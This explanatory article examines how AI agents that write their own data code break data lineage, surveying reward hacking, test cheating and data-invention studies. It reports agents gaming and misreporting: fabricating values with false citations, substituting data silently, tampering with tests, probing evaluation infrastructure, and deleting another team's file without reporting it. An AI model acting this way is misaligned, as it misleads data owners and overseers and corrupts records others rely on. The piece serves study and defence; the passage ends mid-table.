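# AI agents that write their own data code: how workarounds break data lineage, and how typed interfaces, sandboxes and other limits help

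## What data lineage is and why free code can escape it

Data lineage, also called data provenance, is the record of the sources and steps that produced a piece of data. For a sales figure on a company dashboard, the lineage runs back from the chart to a summary table, then to a cleaned list of orders, then to the file that the web shop exported overnight. Organisations keep these records because the people who read a figure have rarely seen where it came from.

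Most business data reach their readers through a pipeline, a fixed sequence of transformations that turns source data into the tables, figures or files people use. Engineers write the steps once and a scheduler runs them every night. Because the steps stay the same, software can track the data's lineage, meaning which data each output came from. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools or runs code, reads the results, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. If an agent may write and run its own code over the organisation's data, it can produce the same table without using the pipeline, and the lineage software may not record how.

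### What a code interpreter adds

A language model on its own only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text is turned into action. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each and outputs a structured call. A host program executes the call and returns the result, which may change what the model does next. The paper defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit.

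Many tools do one thing, such as looking up an order or sending an email. A code interpreter is a tool that takes a whole program as input. The agent writes Python or SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the host runs it. The agent can then reach anything the program can, including files on the machine, databases whose passwords are stored in the environment, and web services. An engineer can work out what an agent could do with ten narrow tools by reading the list of them, but there is no such list for an interpreter.

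How much this matters depends on whether the agent is allowed to change data. Ang, Huang and colleagues observe in *Agentic Data Environments* that today's data agents are mostly read-only. Such an agent might estimate last quarter's revenue from the accounts without changing them. They contrast this with an agent that also reconciles the discrepancies it finds and files the tax return, changing records that other people rely on at each step. A wrong write can mislead more people than a wrong answer, because it stays in the table and affects everyone who uses it afterwards, not just the person who asked.

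### A shop with a missing day

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. An online shop exports its orders every night into a table called `orders`:

| order | day | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 2 March | 120 | paid |
| 1002 | 2 March | 80 | paid |
| 1002 | 2 March | 80 | paid |
| 1003 | 3 March | 240 | paid |
| 1004 | 3 March | 60 | cancelled |
| 1005 | 5 March | 260 | paid |

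The pipeline has two steps. One drops duplicates and cancelled orders and stores the remaining four rows as `clean_orders`. The other adds up the amounts for each day and stores the totals as `daily_revenue`, from which a dashboard draws its chart:

| day | revenue |
|---|---|
| 2 March | 200 |
| 3 March | 240 |
| 5 March | 260 |

There is no row for 4 March. The shop traded that day, but the export failed and the file never arrived. The missing file holds a single paid order of 130, which nobody at the shop can see yet. Before each refresh, the dashboard checks that `daily_revenue` has a figure above zero for every day. The check fails, the refresh stops, and a manager tells an agent with a code interpreter and a database password to get the refresh to pass.

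The table's owner would want the agent to fetch the missing file and rerun the pipeline, or report that it could not. But one line of code that writes 250 into the empty slot also makes the refresh pass, and 250 looks natural on the chart between 240 and 260. Inventing the value is one of several shortcuts the agent could take, and it is enough to show what happens to the lineage.

### Entities, activities and agents

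The common vocabulary for lineage comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard with three core types. An entity is a thing whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a table or a single figure. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as a nightly query. An agent is whatever bears responsibility for an activity. This meaning is broader than the usual one in AI, because it includes people and organisations as well as running software. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents therefore already fit into PROV, then extends the standard to cover prompts and model calls.

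Three relations do most of the work. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another. In PROV's notation the shop's pipeline looks like this:

```
used(clean, orders)
wasGeneratedBy(clean_orders, clean)
wasDerivedFrom(clean_orders, orders)

used(sum_by_day, clean_orders)
wasGeneratedBy(daily_revenue, sum_by_day)
wasDerivedFrom(daily_revenue, clean_orders)
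```

Drawn from left to right, this is a chain of `orders`, the cleaning step, `clean_orders`, the adding-up step and `daily_revenue`. The arrows between them point left, from each item to the one it depended on. The scheduler that started both steps is attached to the chain as the responsible agent, acting on behalf of the shop's data team.

The relation *wasDerivedFrom* has to be recorded separately because the other two relations do not imply it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, yet the painting does not derive from that paint. Derivation requires that the first thing influenced the second, and the standard leaves it to others to establish whether it did. Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that opens `clean_orders`, finds nothing for 4 March, and writes a new row with the value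 250, which is hard-coded in the script. The script used `clean_orders` and generated the row, but the 250 does not come from any order. Lineage software that infers derivation from reads and writes alone will wrongly show the row as derived from `clean_orders`.

PROV also allows a thing to count as a new entity once it has changed (a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities). By that standard, the versions of `daily_revenue` before and after the agent's write are different entities with different histories. Tools that record lineage under the table's name treat them as one.

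### Logs, versions and reruns

Organisations keep several other records that overlap with lineage, and it is easy to suppose that one of them would do instead.

An activity log lists events in order: a script started at 02:10, ran a query at 02:11 and wrote one row at 02:12. The log shows that the write followed the query, but not whether the value came from the query. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's traces, which are the instructions, tool calls and outputs of a run, from provenance, which adds typed relations among those items. The paper adds that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the shop example, an error message about a missing day prompts the agent to write 250, but the message is not evidence for that number.

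Version control stores successive states of files. Git, the standard system for code, can show who changed the query behind `daily_revenue` and when. But the repository doesn't hold the table's rows, and a throwaway script that an agent runs once may never enter it. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Bauplan that applies version control to data. Each commit maps every table in the catalogue to the exact snapshot that was current at that moment. An engineer could use these commits to find the one in which the row for 4 March first appears, and could undo it. But the two snapshots would show only the table before and after the change. To learn what the 250 came from, the engineer would have to look at the code that ran in between.

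Reproducibility is also distinct from lineage. A result is reproducible if the same steps on the same inputs give it again. A script with 250 typed into it meets that test because it returns 250 every time, even if there is no record of where the number came from. A figure can also have complete lineage but be impossible to reproduce, for instance because a nightly job has overwritten last month's contents of the source table.

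### Declared lineage

Lineage software gets its information from declarations in the pipeline's code, from the text of queries, or from the engine while it runs.

dbt, a tool for building tables inside a data warehouse, is a good example of declaration. Its users write each table as a query in a file of its own, called a model. Where one model needs another, they write `ref('clean_orders')` in place of the table's actual name. According to dbt Labs' *About ref function*, the function fills in the full name and also supplies the references from which dbt builds its dependency graph. The graph exists before anything has run. In PROV's terms it is closer to a plan than to a history, and it is right as long as everybody keeps to the plan.

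People can bypass `ref` while still using dbt. A model that reads `my_schema.orders` by its direct name gets the same rows but adds no arrow to the graph. For this reason, dbt Labs' *Best practices* tells users always to use `ref`, and dbt Labs' *Direct Join to Source* documents a check that flags models with hard-coded names. dbt can also miss a `ref` inside a conditional branch, because it looks for references while it parses the files. dbt Labs recommends repeating the reference in an SQL comment, which dbt accepts as a dependency. This restores the missing arrow, but it also means that a comment can create an arrow between models even when no data flows between them.

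An agent's script is harder to catch because it lies outside the project. It opens its own connection to the database and inserts a row into `daily_revenue`. No model has changed, so the check for hard-coded names has nothing to flag, and the write leaves the dependency graph unchanged.

### Lineage parsed from queries

A parser works from the text of the queries that people and programs have sent to the database. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) defines lineage at two levels. Table-level lineage lists the input tables that contribute to a query's output. Column-level lineage lists, for each output column, every input column in which a change could alter the output's values. This includes columns that the query refers to but does not take output values from. In the shop, `amount` contributes directly to the revenue figure, while `status` is used only to select which orders to keep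 during cleaning. Both belong to the lineage because an error in either would change the total.

The program, LineageX, stores each query under the name of the table or view it creates (a view is a saved query that behaves like a table). It turns the query into a syntax tree and collects columns as it walks the tree from the source tables up to the output columns. If it reaches a view it has not yet processed, it processes that view before finishing the current query. The order matters because `SELECT *`, SQL's shorthand for "all columns", cannot be resolved until the view's columns are known. In the paper's example, also an online shop, an older tool called SQLLineage listed four columns that one view did not have. For a second view, it drew one arrow from "everything" to "everything" and left out the four real arrows.

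Parsing needs only a log of queries and no access to the database, but it is limited to what the query text contains. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), which uses the same underlying parser as LineageX, describes several resulting problems. Without a view's definition, the parser records the view as the source rather than the tables beneath it. It can fail to trace names that change through many nested subqueries. It also can't trace columns through a stored procedure, a program that lives inside the database and runs when a query calls it by name, because a statement such as `CALL compute_churn(...)` doesn't name the columns that the procedure reads or writes.

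Free code turns this last gap into the normal case. Suppose the agent queries `clean_orders`, works on the result in Python, and then sends the database this statement:

```
INSERT INTO daily_revenue VALUES ('2026-03-04', 250)
```

The log now holds a query that reads one table and a statement that writes to another. A parser can parse both correctly and still find no connection between them, because the step that produced the 250 ran in Python, between the two. The parser's output would be the same if the Python had correctly added up real orders, so no one can tell from it whether the number was calculated honestly or invented.

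### Lineage observed at run time

The remaining method is to record lineage while jobs run. In OpenLineage, an open standard, running jobs send events about the datasets they read and write, and a server combines the events from many jobs into one graph, as OpenLineage's *Object Model* explains. For Spark, an engine that spreads data processing over many machines, OpenLineage's *Main Concepts* describes a listener inside the engine that identifies the datasets from each job's query plan as the job executes. The listener therefore records what jobs did, and a hard-coded table name that would leave a gap in dbt's graph doesn't affect it.

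This method does depend on the code running where the listener is. Databricks, a large data platform, automatically captures lineage down to the column, but according to its page *Lineage in Unity Catalog*, tables must be registered in its catalogue and queries must go through its SQL interfaces or Spark's DataFrame interface. The page also lists several gaps. Work in Spark's older, lower-level interface (RDDs) leaves no lineage, and neither do the tables that a user-written function reads inside its own body. A renamed table loses its lineage, which is a problem because scripts commonly build a replacement table and then rename it into place. Some of these gaps are specific to Databricks rather than inherent in the method. For example, OpenLineage lists RDD jobs among those that post events to its listener.

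Microsoft offers the same platform on its cloud, and its documentation says the column lineage table omits events that have no source, such as an insert with explicit values. The shop's 250 would therefore produce no column lineage. The coarser table-level record can hold a write with a target and an empty source, so somebody looking for writes of that kind might well find the agent's row. They could not rely on finding it, though, because Microsoft also warns that both tables cover only a subset of reads and writes, with a record only where the system can infer the lineage.

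Ang and colleagues point out that agents query a database, process the results in Python, write files, build prompts and commit the output back to storage, while provenance kept inside the database covers only part of that path. If the model chose 250 because an earlier query result contained 240 and 260, the number has a derivation of a sort, but it runs through the text given to the model. One response would be to track activity at a lower level that every program has to pass through, as earlier research on "transparent computing" did by tracking bytes and requests to the operating system. Ang and colleagues object that such tracking shows how data move between processes and files, but not how information does. It could establish that the script read from the database and later wrote to it, but not whether a day's total passed from the read to the write.

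After the agent's write, the lineage of `daily_revenue` still looks complete. The pipeline's ordinary runs have recorded links back to `clean_orders` and `orders`, and at the table level those links seem to cover every row, including the one for 4 March. Row-level lineage would expose the gap, but few systems keep it by default.

### What people lose with the lineage

People most often use lineage to find out how far an error has spread. Databricks describes searching downstream from a table to the reports that depend on it, and upstream from a strange figure to the place where the data went wrong. Say the missing file turns up a week later and the true revenue for 4 March is 130. The shop now has to correct everything that used the 250. If a stock forecast read that figure from `daily_revenue` through the pipeline, the lineage graph shows the connection. But if the agent also saved the table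 as a spreadsheet and someone used it to plan the advertising budget, the graph doesn't show that the budget needs correcting too.

Deletion has the same problem. A shop that has to erase a customer's data must know every place the data went, and Zhang and colleagues cite European and American privacy law among the reasons to trace sensitive columns. A copy of `orders` in an agent's working folder doesn't appear in the lineage record, so the shop may miss it. Analyses also become harder to reproduce. An analyst who reruns the shop's documented pipeline gets a table without 4 March and cannot find out why the published table includes it.

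Auditors also use lineage, and banking supervisors already expect it from large banks in the euro area. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) calls for complete and up-to-date lineage for a bank's key risk indicators and the data elements beneath them. The lineage should start where the bank first captures the data and go down to the level of attributes, which in practice often means columns. One purpose is to trace data quality incidents back to their source in good time. The guide also says banks should document and control manual workarounds, for example by requiring a second person's approval and keeping an audit trail of changes and overrides.

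The guide sets out the minimum that the ECB expects under national laws that implement the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. It is not itself a law, and the ECB says it adds no new requirements, but persistent failures can lead to sanctions or higher capital requirements. Banks were far from meeting this standard even before agents were involved. In a review that began in 2016, none of 25 large banks fully followed the international principles behind the guide, and in 2024 the ECB still described adequate capabilities as the exception. Its inspectors had found large miscalculations of risk ratios, caused in part by extensive manual adjustments. An agent that types a figure into a risk table makes the same kind of adjustment, and nobody approves it unless the bank has arranged for that.

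## What counts as a workaround, and why agents find them

A workaround satisfies the stated task, or the checks on it, without deriving the data the way its owner intended. Typing 250 into the shop's revenue table is a workaround even if 250 is the correct revenue, because the definition depends on how the agent got the number. An agent that reports that it could not find the missing file has not used a workaround, because the task is still undone. An agent that recovers the file and reruns the pipeline has not used one either, because it followed the intended derivation.

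AI researchers mostly write about reward hacking, which overlaps with workarounds. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at many tasks and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Reward hacking first meant raising that score without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers now also use the term for deployed agents that pass a check without doing the job. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers the word cheating, which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal in a way the task should not permit. Both terms assume that somebody has set a score or written down rules, but a company's data may only have an owner with a view of where the numbers should come from.

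### Bugs, attacks, sabotage and improvisation

Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the cleaning step and forgets to drop the duplicate of order 1002. Revenue for 2 March comes out at 280 instead of 200, and the check still passes. This is an ordinary bug. The code follows the intended derivation with a mistake in it, so an engineer can correct one line and keep the rest. A workaround can't be fixed that way, because the agent has replaced the intended derivation with another. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes a similar distinction for model training. Some wrong programs pass because the tests happen to miss the error, while in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness.

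In an attack through planted instructions, an outsider writes a command into a customer comment, and the agent reads the comment as part of its data and follows the command. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, distinguish reward hacking from such attacks because reward hacking needs no attacker. A filter that looks for hostile text would therefore find nothing wrong in the shop's case.

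Unlike sabotage, a workaround doesn't require an aim to harm the owner. AISI applies its label without implying intent to deceive. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from metadata. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

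Workarounds are hardest to distinguish from improvisations that the owner would approve. Say the agent finds the missing orders in the web shop's backup, loads them through the pipeline and leaves a note. Nobody planned that route, but the owner would probably be pleased. A workable test is whether the owner would accept the figure knowing every source and step behind it. The figure from the backup passes, and an estimate of 250 might pass, but only if the chart labels it as an estimate. The test only works if the owner finds out what the agent did. It also depends on owners knowing their own requirements in advance, and *The Verification Horizon* observes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes what they left out.

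### Four shortcuts to a passing refresh

The 250 combined two shortcuts, since the agent both invented the value and wrote it into the table from outside the pipeline. Either can occur without the other, and there are two more ways to get the refresh to pass:

| shortcut | what the agent does | 4 March on the chart | what the lineage graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| substitution (using other data in place of the right data) | saves last year's file for 4 March, with the year changed, where the missing file should be, then reruns the pipeline | 190 | the row comes from this year's export, which is false |
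| fabrication (supplying values with no source) | adds a line to the adding-up query that supplies 250 for 4 March | 250 | the row comes from `clean_orders`, which is false |
| bypass write (writing to a table outside the pipeline) | finds 130 on the payment company's statement and types it into `daily_revenue` | 130 | nothing about the statement |
| check tampering (weakening the test) | changes the check so that it ignores days without a row | no figure | nothing about the check |

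The substituted file is the hardest of these to detect from the lineage, because it enters the pipeline by the normal route. The pipeline cleans and totals the data and records each step correctly. Only the file's contents are wrong, and lineage software doesn't examine them. Other forms of substitution are easier to catch. For example, if the agent had copied the rows from an archive table with a single SQL statement, a parser would probably have recorded the copy.

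The fabricated 250 is now in the pipeline's own query, which still reads `clean_orders`, so the table-level graph doesn't change. Git would show the added line if the shop keeps its queries there and somebody reads the change. Both the 190 and the 250 are silent failures, meaning the run ends without an error and gives a plausible but wrong result.

The bypass write produces the right figure, but the shop cannot show why it is right. If the pipeline rebuilds `daily_revenue` from scratch the next night, the 130 disappears because no order in `clean_orders` would produce it, and the check fails again.

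When an agent tampers with a check, the data and the lineage graph remain accurate, but people who see a refreshed dashboard wrongly assume that the old check passed. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the same weakness in machine-learning work, where an agent judged by a single score can raise it by compromising the evaluation instead of improving the model.

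### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting workarounds from agents with free code runs as follows:

1. Developers train agents to meet checks, and users prompt them to.
2. Many different programs meet any finite set of checks.
3. Free code puts all of those programs within the agent's reach.
4. Software records lineage mainly along the intended path.

The premises about programs, reach and lineage show that a run can pass every check and still leave no accurate record of its lineage. How often this happens depends on how agents use the opportunity, which depends on their training, their instructions and the task.

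### Do agents aim at the check?

NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully, or models will converge on unintended solutions that score well. Hu and colleagues deliberately produced this effect, which is known as reward hacking. They trained four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on programming problems for 500 steps, and rewarded programs that passed under a standard testing tool with known weaknesses. They also ran the programs through a stricter evaluator that played no part in the training. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the pass rate under the standard tool rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Reward hacking also emerged when the prompt didn't mention the weaknesses and the models had met them only in documents during earlier training. The experiment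 shows that training can amplify the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often commercial training does so, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the weaknesses in both cases.

Prompts can have a similar effect without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. The shop manager's request to get the refresh to pass is this kind of instruction, because it makes passing the check the goal.

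Developers can also train models to avoid workarounds. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team added a monitor that reviewed each training run's commands, network access and edits, and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Across three software benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor produced these figures, so a pass that used a shortcut it didn't recognise would be counted as a pass without one. Even so, a model's tendency to take shortcuts to pass a check seems to depend a good deal on how developers train it.

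### Can wrong programs pass the checks?

The shop's check accepts any positive number for 4 March, although the true figure is 130. A stricter check can make things worse. Suppose the data team requires each day's figure to be within 30% of the average of the days on either side. For 4 March that average is 250, so the check accepts anything from 175 to 325. It accepts the invented 250 and last year's 190 but rejects the true 130.

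Software tests leave the same kind of gap, and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured its size. They wrote 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that exercise features one at a time. Hidden tests then combine those features as a real user would, without adding any requirement. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

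gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

On the database task, for example, some agents wrote a separate handler for each type of query. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it could not combine its handlers within one query.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap grew with the size of the task, rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code at the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict the gap for any particular task.

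The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and had the program look them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

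Zhao and colleagues also report that deliberate exploits of this sort were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed when combined, which are closer to bugs than to workarounds as defined here. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that wrong programs pass finite checks, but much weaker evidence of how often agents deliberately get around them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

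The effect of adding more checks varies by task. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and they can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

### How much can free code reach?

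An agent can run only the programs that its permissions, network access and ability allow, but people who set up agents often underestimate how much an agent can do. AISI once misconfigured a security test, which made it impossible to solve. The model AISI was testing wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

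*The Verification Horizon* includes a survey of the approaches a Qwen model took to repairing software during training. About 60% of all its runs passed the tests.

| behaviour | share of runs | pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| searching the project's version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| writing the repair around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
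| tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The Qwen Team calls these behaviours susceptible to hacking, though a run that includes one can pass without its help. Most of the behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate than usual, possibly because the team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut network access where a task didn't need it. Retrieving an existing solution was still associated with a higher pass rate. Of the four data shortcuts, substitution is the closest to retrieving an existing solution, and check tampering corresponds to changing the tests or the program that runs them. A bypass write has no counterpart in the list, because software tests check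 the files an agent leaves behind, and editing those files is the agent's job.

Limiting what agents can access reduces cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. Access is also the factor that data owners can do the most about.

### Does lineage cover only the intended path?

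This premise describes current tools and has exceptions, so the word "mainly" matters. For instance, a listener inside the database engine can record a copy that nobody planned, if the agent makes the copy through that engine. Some workarounds leave a true record only because the agent happened to choose a route that the software monitors. An organisation could also move its recording to places that every route must pass through, and then neither the premise nor the conclusion would hold.

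### How often agents cheat in coding tests

Most measurements of this behaviour come from programming, though some come from studies of scientific data analysis. The design closest to the shop's problem is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicts with another. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. No honest program can pass such a task, so every pass is a cheat and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. The shop's agent is in much the same position if the missing file is gone for good.

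In repairs to real software projects with many files, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it cheated on 2.9%. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the repairs with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. An agent working on the dashboard can usually retry any number of times.

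Those models are now old. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models, including some of the newest. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the range, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

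The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This scenario is closer to data work than most programming puzzles are, because the damage falls on people who never saw the task.

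AISI found that every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 14.1%, according to a Chinese news report on the study (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The complaints are unverified and come from people who chose to post them. They show that users run into the problem, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many runs went without problems.

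### Three objections

Human analysts cut corners too, and the definition of a workaround applies equally to them. The manual adjustments that the ECB found at banks involved no AI agent. The coding benchmarks tested only agents, so they don't show that agents are worse than people. However, analysts and agents differ in how they account for a workaround afterwards. A manager can ask an analyst about an odd figure a week later and usually get a usable answer. When AISI questioned models about their own attempts to cheat, the models admitted them only some of the time and called the behaviour wrong in under half of cases. The Claude models tested in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) did admit their cheats when asked, but rarely volunteered them.

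Agents may also readily copy one another's workarounds. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. If one agent leaves a script in a shared folder that fills in a missing day of data, the next agent could copy its method.

Evidence suggests that better models use workarounds less often, though not that they will stop entirely. In Gray Swan's figures, the rate varies by a factor of nearly eighty depending on the model, and Faisal reports a fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Stronger models also had smaller gaps in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but none had a gap of zero.

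But capability alone doesn't seem to drive the improvement. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences largely to how developers train each model. On the short problems from *ImpossibleBench*, Ghosh found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of tasks and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Low rates may also depend on easy tasks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks showed more on harder variants, which suggests that training suppresses the behaviour only while an honest solution is available. None is available when a source file no longer exists. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that starts 1,000 agent runs a night would expect about eight workarounds a night, if the rate carried over to its own work.

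Clear instructions can sharply reduce cheating, but their effect varies by model and task. On short problems with conflicting tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain when a test was flawed. The same wording left OpenAI's o3 at 33%, and on repairs to real projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag the task for a human and end the run lowered GPT-5's rate on those repairs from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

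In the training experiments by Hu and colleagues, prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. One of the trained models could still identify the mechanisms as hacks, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking. Whoever writes an instruction also has to anticipate the shortcut. "Do not invent values" rules out making up the 250 but not using last year's file. "If a day's file is missing, stop and tell me" rules out both. The shop manager should certainly have written that, but only someone who already suspected a file might be missing would think to.

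### What coding tests cannot show about data work

The rates above don't transfer directly to data pipelines. *ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when they can't complete a task honestly, and nobody has established how often that happens with data tasks. A company whose files nearly always arrive might see few workarounds, even from a model that cheats on half of the impossible tasks.

Coding researchers can also compare a program with hidden tests or a known correct answer. The shop has no correct total for 4 March to check against, because producing that total is the agent's job. A program that contains a cheat also stays in the project, where a reviewer can read it, whereas a script that fills a table may be gone when the run ends, leaving only the number.

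The two fields also define cheating differently. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test with information beyond what the test's designers intended it to have. In a company, the owner may want the agent to use information from an unexpected place. Using the payment company's statement would count as contamination in a test, but the statement is a good source for the shop, provided somebody records that the figure came from there. A coding benchmark scores whether the result is right and, at most, whether the agent broke a rule to get it. If no rule forbade the write, the benchmark would count an agent that typed the correct 130 directly into `daily_revenue` as an honest success.

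## Substituted and invented data in agents' analyses

Studies of agents doing scientific analysis are closer to the shop's problem than coding tests are, because a scientific result depends on where its numbers came from. Researchers can also compare what an agent reported with the files it left behind. These comparisons have found invented values and swapped datasets, along with many unintentional errors.

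Lineage can fail in three ways in this kind of work, and all three would mislead the shop's manager looking at the chart. If the agent types in the 130 from the payment company's statement, the record of the source is missing. If it uses last year's file as this year's without saying so, the record is false. If it makes the same swap but notes it in its log, the record is true, but nobody will act on it unless they open the log.

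### Invented and swapped climate data

*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of such incidents, describing 28 of them. The group, based mainly at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, built four agent systems between 2023 and 2026. One analyses archives of climate model output, another answers questions about local climate, a third is a variant of the second that assesses climate risk, and the fourth searches an archive of environmental data. The group included incidents that someone had recorded at the time or that it could trace to a particular session, log, code change or published output.

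The catalogue shows what can go wrong in real data work, but the group warns readers not to infer from it how often errors occur. The local climate system had little formal logging, and the catalogue could not include errors that nobody noticed.

Several entries describe agents that invented data after failing to get real data. In two of the systems, agents whose downloads had failed filled variables with random numbers and named them as if they were climate model output. The group's code checker now blocks this pattern and has already done so in practice. In another run, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last at a payment page that no agent could get past. The run continued with made-up values in place of the missing data, and a person caught this only by reading the final response.

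Early versions of the risk system invented lookup tables and long-term climate averages, presented them with high confidence, and cited real datasets as their source. These citations were false records, since a reader who followed one would find a real dataset that had nothing to do with the numbers. It is less clear that an agent decided to do this during a run. In response, the group now requires tools to return an explicit failure if they cannot reach their real source.

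In other incidents, the replacement data were real. For one regional study, the climate archive system had a list of ten selected models, including three high-resolution versions chosen because they could represent the region's mountains. In a follow-up session, the system retrieved standard-resolution versions of those three but still presented the result as "the ten selected models". The write-up footnoted smaller substitutions but omitted this one, which undermined the reason for choosing those three models.

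Agents also failed to use the right data when they had it. One agent found the file of grid-cell areas needed for a correct average, but used a rough approximation based on latitude instead. The result was acceptable only by luck. In another run, an agent needed a map of which cells were land and took one from a climate model it was supposed to be evaluating. It disclosed the shortcut in a code comment, which few readers of the finished comparison would have seen.

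### Defects in the surrounding software

Some incidents that look like substitution come from ordinary bugs in the software around the agent. One system kept downloaded files in a local cache for reuse, and labelled each file of observations by variable, years and region, but not by month. After a request for June to August, a request for the whole year returned the same summer file, and the system reported a successful match. The summer data then became the baseline for comparing several climate models. The agent couldn't notice the error because the system's message didn't show the months.

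Kuznetsov and colleagues list several more defects of this kind:

| defect | what the analysis received | how people found it |
|---|---|---|
| a cache rounded a region's coordinates to one decimal place | data for a different region nearby | an audit; the defect was still open at the time of writing |
| a retrieval tool checked a request's start date but not its end date | a shortened series, stored as if it were complete | an audit |
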